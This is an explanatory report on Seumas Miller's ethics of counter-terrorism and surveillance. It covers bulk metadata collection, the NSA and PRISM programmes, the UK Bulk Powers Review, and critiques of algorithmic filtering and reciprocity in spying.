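# Seumas Miller on counter-terrorism, bulk data collection and algorithmic surveillance

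## Terrorism as crime, shared responsibility and the right to privacy

Counter-terrorism ethics is the part of applied philosophy about what a state may do to prevent terrorist attacks and catch those responsible. The subject is hardest for liberal democracies because the available measures, from detention to monitoring phone records, restrict rights that such states exist to protect. Seumas Miller has written on it since the 2000s. He is a professor of philosophy in the graduate school of policing and security at Charles Sturt University in Canberra, and holds research posts at Oxford and at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The biography accompanying *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report on military AI from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, lists more than 250 articles and 22 books, including a study of when police and soldiers may kill.

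### The framework of the 2009 book

The seven chapters of *Terrorism and counter-terrorism* (Miller 2009) cover the varieties of terrorism, its definition, collective responsibility, terrorism as crime, war and states of emergency, torture, and bioterrorism. None covers data collection, but the book gives a framework for deciding which powers a state may use and when. Miller's views on surveillance come from later papers, many of them co-written.

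The legal scholar Draghici (2009) reviewed the book in some detail in *Terror and Beyond*. Miller defines terrorism as violence that aims to change how a social or political group behaves, for a political or military goal, using methods that violate human rights and relying on publicity to spread fear. When such an attack happens in a country at peace, Miller regards it as close to an ordinary crime, which the police should investigate and the courts should try and punish. But he thinks terrorism does more damage to law and order than a murder for money does, since attacks recur, frighten people who were nowhere near them, and ultimately amount to an attack on the state. Miller thinks this justifies some extra interference with citizens' freedoms, including free speech and privacy, so long as the law clearly limits the added police powers and the police are held accountable. He does not think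 it justifies shooting suspects on sight or detaining them indefinitely without trial.

Miller holds, however, that where fighting has turned a region into a de facto theatre of war, a state may be justified in shooting known terrorists on sight or targeting them for assassination. This is permissible only if criminal justice cannot contain the attacks, military methods are likely to do so, and no other strategy promises better results overall. The state must also keep its measures proportionate to the threat and limit them to the area and period that require them. Even then, it may not sacrifice innocent foreigners to save its own citizens, and still less to save its own soldiers. Miller also accepts that a government may restrict some rights temporarily in a state of emergency, which falls between peace and war, provided that the law specifies precisely which powers each agency gets, sets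 out how those powers end, and lets judges oversee their use.

Miller rejects a mixed approach, in which a state treats the same prisoner as a criminal or as an enemy combatant, whichever is convenient at the time. This gives the prisoner the worst of both.

The facts of an attack do not always settle whether to treat it as a crime or an act of war. In *Security and Privacy*, which Miller co-wrote, Kleinig, Mameli and colleagues (2011) compared the two attacks on the World Trade Center. The United States prosecuted the 1993 bombers for serious crimes, although their plan to topple one tower against the other was arguably the more radical. It responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 by invading Afghanistan. The book also covered electronic surveillance, the mining of personal data and profiling, which the 2009 chapters had not.

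The limits on surveillance depend heavily on whether terrorism is treated as war or as crime. Miller and Bossomaier (2021) point out in *Privacy, Encryption and Counter-Terrorism* that military intelligence gathering in wartime is largely unrestricted, whereas domestic police work starts from a strong presumption in favour of the citizen's privacy, and the police may need a judge's warrant to override it. They concede that the line has blurred. They ask, without answering, whether someone whom the police suspect of planning to join Islamic State abroad, but who has not yet left, is an ordinary citizen or something closer to an enemy fighter. Under the 2009 framework, the answer seems to be that a person living in a peaceful country is at most a criminal suspect, with a suspect's rights.

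The book also argues that an act can be right in one extreme case even though no law should permit it. Torture is the main example. Miller argues that torture might be morally justified if the police know that a terrorist is about to detonate a nuclear device, the terrorist will not say how to stop it, and torture is both necessary and sufficient to save innocent people. But he argues that legalising torture is never justified. A law that permits a practice which encroaches on human rights needs a stronger justification than a single act does.

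Draghici asks whether an officer who commits such a "justifiable" crime should still face criminal responsibility. If a court punishes the officer, the state penalises someone for doing what was, by hypothesis, right. If prosecutors let every such officer go, other officers will come to expect it, and the exception will become a permission in practice. A defender of the book could reply that the court should convict the officer but pass a light sentence, which keeps the ban in force and still takes the circumstances into account. That seems workable as long as such cases stay very rare.

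The dilemma does not apply to surveillance programmes, but this does not make them easier to defend. A database on a whole population needs a budget, staff and standing orders, so nobody can excuse it as one officer's desperate act. Miller therefore has to justify it by the higher standard he sets for laws. Draghici's objection weakens the chapter on torture but leaves the part of the framework that matters for data mostly intact.

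### The European Research Council project

The later papers on data came largely out of one grant. The European Research Council, which funds academic research for the EU, awarded Miller €2.5 million for a five-year project at Delft, according to Delta's *2.5 million euros to study terrorism*, an article in the university's newspaper. The project began in 2016 and ended on 30 September 2021, the last day that CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* covers. (CORDIS is the European Commission's public record of the research it funds.)

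The project's stated objective, also on CORDIS, was to work out how to define international terrorism and what notion of collective moral responsibility counter-terrorism needs. It also aimed to determine which tactics are effective, morally permissible and consistent with liberal democracy, and how to redesign security agencies accordingly. The tactics listed were targeted killing, drone warfare, preventive detention and bulk metadata collection of the kind the US National Security Agency carried out.

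According to its final report, the team held thirteen workshops, at which researchers presented 75 papers, and conducted 25 in-depth interviews in seven countries, some of them with former heads of intelligence agencies such as the CIA. It published 54 academic articles, and one of its two doctoral theses dealt with the efficacy and ethics of bulk data collection. The report gives much less detail about its findings. Its research questions mention bulk data collection on citizens as a possible case of overreach by security agencies, while its conclusions include the practice among measures that might be justified under certain conditions, "if proven to be effective". That is a substantial condition, and the report does not state whether anyone has met it.

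In an interview for CORDIS's *Ensuring counterterrorism strategies and tactics are ethical*, Miller said that every tactic the team examined infringes some right, whether to life, free movement, free communication or privacy, but that each could be justified under certain limited conditions. An infringement overrides a right, and it is a violation only if it is unjustified. For example, wiretapping a terrorist under a proper warrant infringes the terrorist's privacy without violating it, but using the same wiretap on a minister's political opponent would be a violation. Miller added that guidelines are not enough, because someone has to decide in each case and an independent body has to check whether the decision fell within them.

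### Responsibility that people hold jointly

The "collective moral responsibility" in the project's title is the joint responsibility of individuals. Miller and Feltes (2021), in *Collective responsibility and counter-terrorism*, hold that only individual people, not groups as such, can be morally responsible for anything. People often act together for an end that none of them could reach alone, each doing a part in the belief that the others will do theirs, as when two men lift a crate onto a truck. Each is then individually responsible for his own contribution and jointly responsible for the outcome, which means that each is responsible for the outcome on condition that the others are too.

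Their example is a terrorist bombing. A team of detectives gathers physical evidence and interviews witnesses and suspects to find out who did it, then gives a brief of evidence to the prosecutors. A jury deliberates and finds the defendant guilty. The process works only if the detectives and jurors keep strictly to their own tasks, but they share the further aim that the courts find the factually guilty, and only them, legally guilty. Miller and Feltes call this a chain of institutional responsibility. It is a sensible way of looking at failures, because when a trial goes wrong, one can ask which link failed and who was responsible for it, without having to blame "the system".

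Counter-terrorism is a much bigger structure of the same kind, for which Miller and Feltes borrow the term "web of prevention" from biosecurity. Governments have to develop an overall strategy, which should presumably address any legitimate grievances that feed support for terrorism. Legislatures write the laws, intelligence agencies collect and analyse information, police pursue criminal investigations, finance officers follow money, journalists inform the public, and social media companies take down material that incites attacks. Miller and Feltes also list citizens as participants but give no example of a citizen's task. This is an awkward gap in a theory that calls counter-terrorism a shared duty, because the agencies want citizens' data. Miller and Feltes leave open whether the citizen's duty is modest, such as reporting what they see and testifying when a court calls them, or more ambitious,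 such as accepting that the state holds records on them.

New police powers may compromise the rights that make a society a liberal democracy, and a counter-terrorism strategy that does so risks undermining what it was meant to protect. The joint duty to protect people from attacks therefore has to be carried out through laws and institutions that also respect individual moral rights.

### Privacy, from one person to a whole population

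Metadata is data about a communication, such as who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Bulk data means large datasets that agencies gather or hold for security purposes, mostly about people whom nobody suspects of anything. Reasonable suspicion is the evidence police need about a particular person before they may investigate or monitor them; "probable cause" is the stricter US standard.

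Miller and Bossomaier count a requirement of suspicion among the principles that constitute a liberal democracy. Under this requirement, the state has no right to look for evidence against a particular citizen, or to select that citizen for monitoring, unless the citizen's own past or present conduct has given it reason to. Bulk data collection is hard to reconcile with this principle, because most of the people whose data an agency collects are not under suspicion at the time.

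On their account, people hold a right to privacy against other people and organisations. It covers the possession of personal information about the right-holder, the observation of their movements and relationships, and the interception of their calls and emails. Metadata can fall under the right even if nobody listens to a call, because a phone company's records are personal information, and an agency that uses them to map a person's past locations is observing that person.

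Privacy is based on autonomy, the right to decide what to think and do. Autonomy includes control over one's private sphere and whom to let into it, so Miller and Bossomaier describe privacy as a right to exclude. This explains why it can be harmless for one person to have a piece of information and an intrusion for another to have it. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness exercises control over that information, but loses that control if an insurer obtains the file without asking.

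Autonomy also depends on privacy in a more practical way. People cannot plan without some freedom from intrusion, and others can thwart a plan once they know of it. Miller and Bossomaier give the examples of a person whose political rivals can track her movements and meetings, and a voter without a secret ballot. They conclude that privacy is a "constitutive human good", something good in itself as part of a human life. They rate anonymity lower, as a means to other things, such as the safety of an undercover officer.

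The right to privacy is not absolute, and its edges are vague. Nobody has a right against being casually glanced at in the street. People arguably do have a right not to have their movements tracked through their smartphones, but the state may override it for, say, a terrorism suspect. Miller and Bossomaier justify this on the grounds that the right to life is generally weightier than the right to privacy. They barely argue for this ranking, though it hardly needs argument in the clear cases, since people must be alive to have plans to keep private.

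Miller and Bossomaier apply the point to encryption. After the San Bernardino shootings of December 2015, in which 14 people died, the FBI wanted Apple to disable the feature that wipes an iPhone after ten wrong passwords. Apple refused, and a third party eventually got into the phone. Some privacy advocates in effect claim an absolute right to uncrackable encryption. Miller and Bossomaier reply that if privacy can be overridden to stop an imminent attack, an absolute right to the strongest means of protecting it does not follow. They do not say that democracies should forbid such encryption, which might be acceptable if the police had other effective ways to investigate. They suggest bulk metadata analysed by machine learning as one possibility, but add that it raises privacy problems of its own.

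When one person's privacy is weighed against another person's life, life usually takes precedence. If nothing else counted, a government could defend almost any database by pointing to a single possible victim. Miller and his co-authors answer this argument by considering the citizenry as a whole. Smith and Miller (2021), in *The ethical application of biometric facial recognition technology*, refer to the "aggregate privacy/autonomy of the citizenry". According to both papers, large-scale violations can create an imbalance of power between state and citizens and so undermine liberal democracy.

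Neither paper explains how small intrusions add up to this, but most of the answer is in the remark about political rivals. If an agency holds one record showing that a woman phoned a trade union office, she has lost very little. But if it holds everyone's records, it can work out who organises the union, who pays for it and which journalists its members talk to. It can do this years later, even for people who interested nobody when it collected the data. Citizens have no comparable view of the agency. The agency gains this power from having the whole set of records, so the gain can't be measured by any one person's loss.

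Both papers illustrate the danger with China's surveillance of the Uighurs, which combines several technologies, including facial recognition. The example shows what a government can do with such a system. It is weaker evidence that the system would turn a democracy into another kind of state, because China had no democratic checks to lose. But the argument needs only the claim that citizens under such a system depend on the government's restraint and are less able to resist if that restraint fails.

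A terrorist threat to life, then, is no longer enough by itself to settle whether surveillance is justified. Smith and Miller think it surely justified to use facial recognition, under warrant, to find a murderer or a suspected terrorist, but they write that a low-level terrorist threat might not justify a database of every citizen's face. They are right to say only "might", because they offer no measure for weighing lives against the privacy of millions. A government that expects to lose five citizens a year to terrorism and one that expects to lose five hundred could each read the passage as supporting its position.

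## When bulk data collection is justified

Just Intelligence Theory sets conditions for intelligence work modelled on those for a just war. Roughly, an agency may collect intelligence only if it aims to remove a threat to national security, acts under a legitimate authority, has no alternative left, has a reasonable chance of success and can expect to do more good than harm. Further conditions limit how it works once it has started. In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis*, Miller (2021) accepts the theory as a starting point but argues that most of it does not apply to intelligence work, because gathering information is too different from fighting.

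### Why Miller rejects the just-war model

Last resort is the just-war condition that fits intelligence work worst. A government should go to war only when nothing else will work, but it has to gather intelligence first, because it needs that intelligence to choose sensibly between war, sanctions and diplomacy. Intelligence work also continues as threats come and go, with no end point comparable to a ceasefire, so the just-war distinction between starting a war and conducting it has no clear counterpart.

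Miller's other main objection is that nobody knows in advance what a piece of intelligence will be worth. In his example, an intelligence unit persuades a disaffected member of a terrorist group to find out whether the group can build a radiological "dirty bomb". The informant learns that it cannot and has no plans to, but his questions arouse suspicion and the group murders him. In hindsight his death achieved nothing, because there was no bomb to stop, but the unit could not have known this without sending him. Any moral assessment it made beforehand was therefore bound to be incomplete.

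This is a good reason not to condemn the unit, but the value of intelligence can still be estimated. Doctors don't know what a scan will show, yet they can judge which scans are worth ordering. An agency that has run the same programme for years can make a similar judgement, because it has a record of what the programme found. Uncertainty may excuse one fruitless inquiry, but it is a poor excuse for a programme that repeatedly produces nothing.

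The point about last resort is also limited. A government should gather some intelligence before it acts, but that does not make every method of gathering it a first resort. For example, a government should read the newspapers before it hides microphones. Miller agrees that some methods are worse than others, and he addresses this under the principle of necessity.

### Three principles, revised for intelligence

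Miller keeps three principles from the ethics of war but changes what they require. The principle of discrimination is that harmful measures should be aimed only at legitimate targets. In war, it forbids soldiers to kill civilians deliberately, even as a means to a good end. Miller thinks it permits much more in intelligence work. An officer might be justified in deceiving a terrorist's innocent relative to get information, but not in killing the relative. Agencies that build bulk databases also collect innocent people's data deliberately, as a means of finding the guilty. Miller again explains the difference by saying that life outweighs privacy. But he still considers it a violation to monitor the calls of a citizen known to be innocent on the off chance of hearing something useful. Bulk collection is uncomfortably similar, though the agency does not single anyone out.

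Under the principle of necessity, an agency may use a harmful method only if the method is needed for a legitimate end and no less harmful method would do. Miller imagines an officer who can get information about a suspected terrorist either from the suspect's phone metadata or by hiding miniature cameras and listening devices in his home. Most people would say that the officer should use the metadata because the hidden devices are not necessary. Miller points out that this can't be the whole explanation, because if either method would work, the metadata is not strictly necessary either, and it would be irrational to use neither.

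He concludes that the principle combines a rule of ordinary rationality, to choose means that achieve one's end, with a moral duty to minimise harm. The moral duty rules out the cameras. Whose harm counts depends on the institution. An army in battle need not minimise harm to enemy soldiers, but domestic intelligence officers should minimise harm both to bystanders and to their targets, whom the law presumes innocent.

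Miller's analysis is clear, but it settles only the easy cases, in which the less harmful method works just as well. He first assumes that the two methods are equally effective, then concedes that metadata would presumably work less well, since some information comes up only in conversation. The duty to minimise harm compares methods that achieve the same end, so it does not determine how much effectiveness the officer should give up to spare the suspect the cameras.

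The remaining principle is proportionality, which requires that the harm done not outweigh the good achieved. Miller shows that it is a separate test with the example of a pickpocket who will escape unless a police officer shoots him in the leg. The shot is necessary and is the least harmful way to stop him, but it is far out of proportion to the theft. Conversely, bugging a known terrorist's home may be proportionate but still wrong if a less intrusive method would have worked just as well.

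### From one operation to a whole database

All these examples are at what Miller calls the micro level, that of a single operation. The macro level covers setting up a bulk database and its general use. Discrimination is hard to satisfy there, since most of the data belongs to innocent people. Applying necessity and proportionality means weighing all the operations the database made possible against all the intrusions, as well as harms that no single operation causes, such as citizens' loss of autonomy in relation to the state and a decline in public trust. Miller admits that these harms build up gradually and are difficult to quantify. The philosopher Scott Robbins offers limited evidence of them in a chapter of *Counter-Terrorism* (2021), which Miller, Henschke and Feltes edited. He cites a Pew poll in which 25 per cent of Americans had changed their online behaviour because they believed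 the government was watching, though the figure does not show how much they changed it.

A practice can pass the tests at one level and fail at the other. Suppose an agency searches the records of a man it wrongly believes to be a terrorist's associate. Miller allows that this search might fail all three tests on its own and yet be justified as part of a long, wide effort that uncovers a network. This concession is risky because an official could defend almost any fruitless search the same way. It seems acceptable only if the agency must record beforehand what the wider effort is and why this man's data belongs in it. Miller does not state this condition.

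In 2016, while Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill, the British government commissioned a review of its bulk powers from David Anderson, a barrister and the country's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) examined four of them: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring communications data from phone and internet companies, hacking equipment in bulk, and holding large personal datasets such as passport records. Anderson's security-cleared team studied some 60 cases that the intelligence agencies supplied, read internal documents and questioned about 85 officials. He found a proven operational case for three of the powers, and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" one for bulk hacking, which the agencies had not yet used. He wrote that alternatives sometimes existed but were often less effective, more dangerous,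 more resource-intensive, more intrusive or slower.

Miller objects that this is a weak notion of necessity, since it counts a method as necessary when the alternative merely takes more resources. He is right about resources, but the other reasons on the list are stronger than he allows. If the alternative is more intrusive or more dangerous, bulk data is the less harmful means, and the duty to minimise harm, which Miller accepts, favours using it. If the alternative is too slow to stop an attack, it does not achieve the end. It would help to know in how many of the 60 cases the alternative's only drawback was that it took more resources.

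Liberty, the civil liberties group, objected more broadly in its *Response to the Report of the Bulk Powers Review* that Anderson had failed to test whether the powers were necessary or to draw conclusions about it. This is not quite fair, since he did ask whether other methods could have achieved the same results. But he judged a power useful if it had made a "significant contribution" to an outcome, and a power can do that even if another method would have worked nearly as well. The agencies also chose the case studies, so these show that bulk data can help, but not how often.

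Anderson's terms of reference excluded proportionality. In a summary on the Independent Reviewer's website (2016), he stressed that he had not been asked to consider whether the powers were desirable or what safeguards they needed, which were matters for Parliament. The review therefore addressed only half of Miller's macro-level question. Parliament passed the bill later that year.

Tom Sorell, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, thinks the review also proves less than it appears to, because its success stories are all defensive. In *Privacy, bulk collection and "operational utility"*, he points out that the agencies use bulk data for other purposes too. It helps MI6 find foreigners who might become agents, and the law allows its use for Britain's economic well-being where this is also relevant to national security. Foreign agents risk their lives, and it is not obvious that citizens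 in general benefit when spies help an arms manufacturer win a contract. Sorell concludes that bulk collection is easiest to justify for counter-terrorism and much harder for these other purposes.

### What the American phone records were worth

Bulk collection did badly in the best-documented test of its usefulness. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, secretly obtained orders requiring Verizon and other phone companies to hand over their customers' call metadata every day. The NSA kept the records in a central database for five years. The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

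The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency in the US executive branch, reviewed the programme with access to classified material and reported in January 2014. Anderson quotes its verdict that the programme had "shown minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". The board knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorist suspect, who was not planning an attack. It produced extra leads on people investigators already knew about, but these largely duplicated what the FBI could find for itself. A separate review group appointed by the president reached a similar conclusion.

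Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015 with the USA Freedom Act. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those connected with particular targets. Even so, the NSA received 434 million call records in 2018, including duplicates, relating to more than 19 million phone numbers, according to PCLOB. PCLOB reported that the agency suspended this collection in early 2019 after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and problems with compliance and data quality. The legal authority for it was due to expire in March 2020. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail Records Program*, wrote that the collection had led to one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019.

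Anderson accepted the verdict on the original programme but denied that it applied to Britain. British agencies could collect data on emails, texts and the location of phones, and they used their data far more often. The NSA queried about 300 starting numbers in 2012, whereas MI5 made 20,042 applications in 2015 for data acquired in bulk. These differences are a good reason not to treat the American result as a refutation of bulk collection in general. But the officials who ran the American programme had also thought it valuable enough to keep renewing, and only an outside body that looked for results discovered how few there were.

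### Does it matter if only software sees the data?

Miller reports an argument that would make much of this weighing unnecessary, though he does not endorse it. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Only software processes most of the data in a bulk database, or else people see it only in anonymised form.
2. An agency does not intrude on someone's privacy, in the sense that matters, until a person sees the data and can tell whom it concerns.
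3. So the agency does not intrude on most of the people in the database.
4. The agency identifies only the people whose data the software picks out.
5. Those people meet the standard of reasonable suspicion, because the software picked them out.
6. Police may already investigate people who meet that standard.
7. So the agency infringes the privacy only of people whom it may investigate anyway.

Miller accepts that filtering and anonymity reduce the intrusion considerably. But he argues that the agency still deliberately intrudes on innocent people, and he doubts that these measures remove the problem altogether.

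Sorell's *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination* gives the fullest defence of the second step. Sorell imagines private letters buried by an earthquake. The writer has lost control of them but has not lost any privacy, so long as nobody is likely to dig them up and read them. Sorell thinks most records in an intelligence database are in much the same position, because the software has no curiosity about anyone and analysts have far too much material to take it all in.

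The comparison with an earthquake is weaker than it looks, because bulk collection is designed to make messages easier to search. A democracy also cannot count on analysts being overwhelmed, because AI models can now read and summarise far more messages than any human staff could. The second step also conflicts with Miller and Bossomaier's account of privacy, in which the right covers who possesses personal information as well as who looks at it.

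Sorell objects to bulk collection's meagre results, to search terms so broad that they put people under suspicion for phoning relatives in Yemen, and to the difficulty of overseeing secret work. He also borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, in which one party dominates another if it could interfere with the other's choices with impunity, even if it never does. Sorell thinks the NSA dominated only a tiny fraction of Americans. That estimate seems too low if the danger lies in what a later government could do with everyone's records.

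The fifth step has a different problem, illustrated here with figures invented for this report. Suppose a country of 60 million people contains 600 terrorists, and the software flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 600 terrorists | 594 | 6 |
| 59,999,400 other people | 599,994 | 59,399,406 |

The software flags about 600,000 people, and roughly one in a thousand of them is a terrorist. A flagged person is about a hundred times more likely to be a terrorist than someone chosen at random, so the flag has some value as evidence. But the police could hardly claim to have reasonable suspicion of someone who is almost certainly innocent. For even half of those flagged to be terrorists, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in a hundred thousand.

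The result is much better if the search begins with someone already under suspicion. If one in a hundred of a known terrorist's contacts is involved in terrorism, half of the contacts flagged by the same software will be involved. The fifth step is therefore most plausible when an agency starts from evidence, and least plausible when it searches a whole population for people who resemble terrorists. Sorell adds in the agencies' defence that a link in the data rarely leads to an arrest, or even to closer surveillance. That limits the harm of a false alarm, but it also suggests that the agencies do not treat a flag as sufficient evidence.

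Robbins proposes judging the filters that decide which emails an agency stores. He describes four stages: equipment on a cable copies an email, filters check it, the agency stores it if it matches, and an analyst may later find it in a search. He thinks the agency has collected the email only at the third stage, much as airport staff have not taken a bag merely because it is on the conveyor belt. To justify a filter, the agency needs evidence that the group the filter picks out is planning or organising an attack on the state doing the collecting.

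Robbins therefore concludes that agencies should not use AI as a filter, which is a stricter rule than any of Miller's. Anyone can check whether it was reasonable to select messages from a certain place, but not even the programmer can explain why a deep-learning system selected one message and not another. An opaque filter might still be more accurate, and so spare more innocent people. Robbins answers that terrorists change how they communicate, partly to escape detection, so accuracy on past messages is poor evidence of accuracy on future ones. This is a strong reason to distrust such a system's test results, but it may not justify a complete ban. For instance, an agency could let AI rank messages already selected by a filter that people can understand.

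Robbins would also require agencies to delete data once the reason for the filter no longer applies. If Britain had collected all communications to and from Ireland because of the Irish Republican Army, under this rule it could not keep them now in case they proved useful. He draws these limits from Just Intelligence Theory, which Miller finds inadequate, and they are more specific than anything in Miller's paper.

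### Warrants and records collected in advance

Miller's own rule for metadata is short. For domestic law enforcement, including intelligence on threats inside the country, he thinks that the solution is "evidently at hand": apply the existing requirements of probable cause or reasonable suspicion to metadata, together with safeguards such as judicial warrants. (He treats foreigners differently.)

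Miller does not make clear whether his rule requires suspicion before the state collects records or only before it searches them. Requiring suspicion before collection would rule out a bulk database of citizens, while requiring it only before a search would permit something close to the NSA programme. Rubel (2015) explains in *Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability in the NSA's Bulk Metadata Program* that analysts could search the records only from a starting number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. NSA officials made that judgment themselves. Miller's rule would involve a judge in the decision, which is a real improvement, but the agency would still hold everyone's call records.

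The second reading fits Miller's paper better, because he treats whether to set up databases as a separate question of necessity and proportionality. It is also the only reading that preserves what agencies value most in bulk data, which is the ability to look up whom a newly discovered suspect was calling last year. They can do this only if someone kept the records. According to Rubel, the court that approved the NSA programme accepted that the agency had to collect everyone's call records to be sure of having the terrorists'. But on this reading the warrant rule does not limit how much the state collects. It also excludes the machine filtering described above, in which software searches everyone's data to find out whom to suspect.

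An alternative to bulk collection is to leave the records with the phone companies, which keep many of them for billing, and let the police obtain a suspect's records with a warrant. Robbins accepts this for data that companies already hold for their own purposes, but he opposes laws that force them to keep more, because such laws turn the companies into intelligence agencies. He argues that the state should itself store any data that is essential to national security, and that nobody should have to keep the rest. Without retention laws, investigators can look only as far back as the companies' ordinary records go. Anderson cites a US National Academy of Sciences study which found that company records could only partly replace bulk collection. The NSA's own database achieved little, so the loss from relying on company records might be small in the United States. Whether it would also be small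 in Britain depends on the evidence behind Anderson's case studies, much of which is secret.

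## Collecting data on foreigners

The warrant rule protects people inside the country. The NSA monitored people outside it through another programme, PRISM, which Snowden's leaks also exposed. The agency obtained foreigners' online communications from American companies such as Google, Facebook and Skype. Miller describes the programme as a set of agreements with these companies, but they had little choice because the law let the government order them to help.

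That law is the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), FISA generally requires the government to show a special court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 dropped this requirement for foreigners abroad. Instead, two senior officials write rules on whom the agencies may target, how they must limit and handle what they collect, and how they may search it. The court reviews the rules, usually once a year, and the agencies then pick the targets themselves. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) by the anoni.net community, which runs a news site on surveillance.

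PRISM is therefore more selective than the phone records programme, which collected everyone's records. But the agency need not suspect a target of anything. It only has to be seeking foreign intelligence and reasonably believe that the person is a foreigner abroad. Miller objects that privacy is a human right, which a German has as much as an American does. He finds the unequal treatment hardest to defend when the foreigners are citizens of allied democracies.

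### Between policing and war

Miller does not conclude that every foreigner should get the protections of domestic law, because he thinks the policing model, which requires individual suspicion and warrants, is too strict and impracticable for intelligence on a hostile state, even in peacetime. He gives little argument for this, but it is easy to supply some. A government that wants to know whether its neighbour is planning an invasion does not suspect the neighbour's defence minister of an ordinary crime, and it cannot always produce evidence against a particular official before it has gathered any intelligence.

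The military model has the opposite fault of permitting too much. Miller accepts that in a war on the scale of the Second World War, the stakes may justify a state in curtailing its own citizens' privacy and almost entirely suspending that of enemy citizens, but only until the fighting ends. If the model were applied in peacetime, Britain could treat the population of France as it treated the population of Nazi Germany.

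These two complaints are about different targets, so a democracy could use both models, following something like police rules towards its friends and something like military rules towards hostile governments. Miller's final position is close to this, with an important exception for private citizens of hostile states.

Miller had already tried to sort the cases with Patrick Walsh, an intelligence scholar at Charles Sturt University. In *Rethinking 'five eyes' security intelligence collection policies and practice post Snowden*, Walsh and Miller (2016) wanted to move beyond a simple contest between privacy and security. They proposed looking at the methods, context and target of each kind of collection, as a first step towards ethical guidelines for the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *Rethinking 'Five Eyes' Security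 Intelligence Collection*, a review on a Brock University wiki, Pendergast lists their methods as wiretapping, metadata and social media, and their contexts as military work and counter-terrorism, counter-espionage, and economics and trade. Pendergast also notes that they separate targets such as authoritarian states and terrorist groups from the citizens whom the agencies serve.

Suppose an agency wants the metadata from two foreign phones, one belonging to a suspected bomber and the other to an ally's trade negotiator. Context and target can explain why the first request is much easier to justify, but calling metadata less intrusive than wiretapping cannot, because the method is the same in both cases. However, the framework only lists things to consider and gives no rule for weighing them when they conflict.

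Walsh and Miller also doubted that metadata would ever be the "golden goose" of intelligence, because analysis was too slow to identify a terrorist before an attack. Pendergast objects that they had just admitted that secrecy made the programmes' effectiveness hard to assess. The objection is fair, although the American review board's findings suggest that Walsh and Miller were right about the phone records programme.

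### Two principles of reciprocity

To justify spying on other states, Miller adds a principle that has no counterpart in just war theory. It comes in two versions.

The retrospective principle of reciprocity derives from "an eye for an eye". A state that suffers a wrong may respond in kind, even if the response is not necessary for self-defence, but it may not do more harm than it suffered. Miller thinks this is too permissive because it would allow retaliation for any purpose. Under his restricted version, state A may spy on state B if B has engaged, or is engaging, in unjustifiable espionage against A, but only for the sake of A's national security.

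Under the prospective principle of reciprocity, Miller wants states to use tit-for-tat to reach a stable arrangement under international law, in which the participants spy on one another rarely or not at all. Tit-for-tat is a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Miller admits that such an arrangement is at best a long-term goal.

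The 2021 version of the retrospective principle had a gap. If B had not spied on A, or had spied for good reasons, the principle gave A no permission to spy on B, however dangerous B might be. Miller closes this gap in a chapter on espionage in Henschke, Miller and colleagues' *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions* (2024). He makes national security the primary justification for spying, with reciprocity only as a supplement, and removes the word "unjustifiable" from the principle. He allows a democracy to spy on an authoritarian state simply to assure itself that the state has no hostile plans, because a government that disregards its own citizens' rights would probably be willing to harm others.

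Miller now calls spying for national security a "contingent liberty right", which nearly all states have as the world currently stands. The legal scholar Lubin also treats spying as a liberty right, and explains that such a right does not oblige anyone else to tolerate its exercise. For example, Britain may send a spy to Moscow, but Russia does not wrong Britain by catching him.

Reciprocity still adds both a permission and a limit. In Miller's example, A's intelligence officers start blackmailing B's officers, a practice that B had banned as immoral. B may now blackmail A's officers in return, but it may not torture them, even if A practises torture. The limit is on harm. If B's spying was fairly harmless, A may not respond by compromising B's whole defensive strategy and leaving it open to attack by a third country. It is less clear what A should do if its own security requires a more damaging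 operation than anything B has done. National security is supposed to be the primary justification, which suggests that A could exceed the limit, but then the limit would restrict A very little.

Miller also concedes in the book with Henschke and colleagues that reciprocity may not apply when the response wrongs someone who had no part in the original wrong. If Chinese military hackers break into an American government network, that gives the NSA no claim on the emails of a student in Chengdu who has done nothing to the United States.

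### An agreement among democracies

Miller applies the prospective principle to the Five Eyes countries and to other liberal democracies, such as those in the EU. All of them have privacy laws and systems of accountability at home. Miller argues that if they believe their own statements that privacy is a human right, they should agree on protocols for collecting intelligence on one another. As far as practicable, these would require probable cause or reasonable suspicion, and a judge's warrant. He recognises that the countries have competing interests, but sees no reason in principle why they could not agree, and does not think the difficulty of reaching agreement is an objection to trying.

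Under such a protocol, the NSA could not read the emails of an engineer in Munich merely because they might be informative. It would need evidence about her in particular and a judge's approval. Miller does not specify whether the judge would be American or German. A German judge would protect her better, but the NSA would have to reveal its interest in her to a foreign court.

Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. Miller expects the threat of tit-for-tat to deter breaches, but a state can copy its partner's last move only if it knows what that move was, and spying is secret. PRISM became public only because a contractor leaked it. If a government gains 1 unit from spying on an ally and would lose 10 if the ally stopped cooperating, the threat works only when the chance of discovery is above one in ten. The protocols would therefore need inspectors, or at least shared records that each side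 could audit. Retaliation could also wrong people who had broken no agreement, for example if Germany answered an American breach by reading ordinary Americans' emails.

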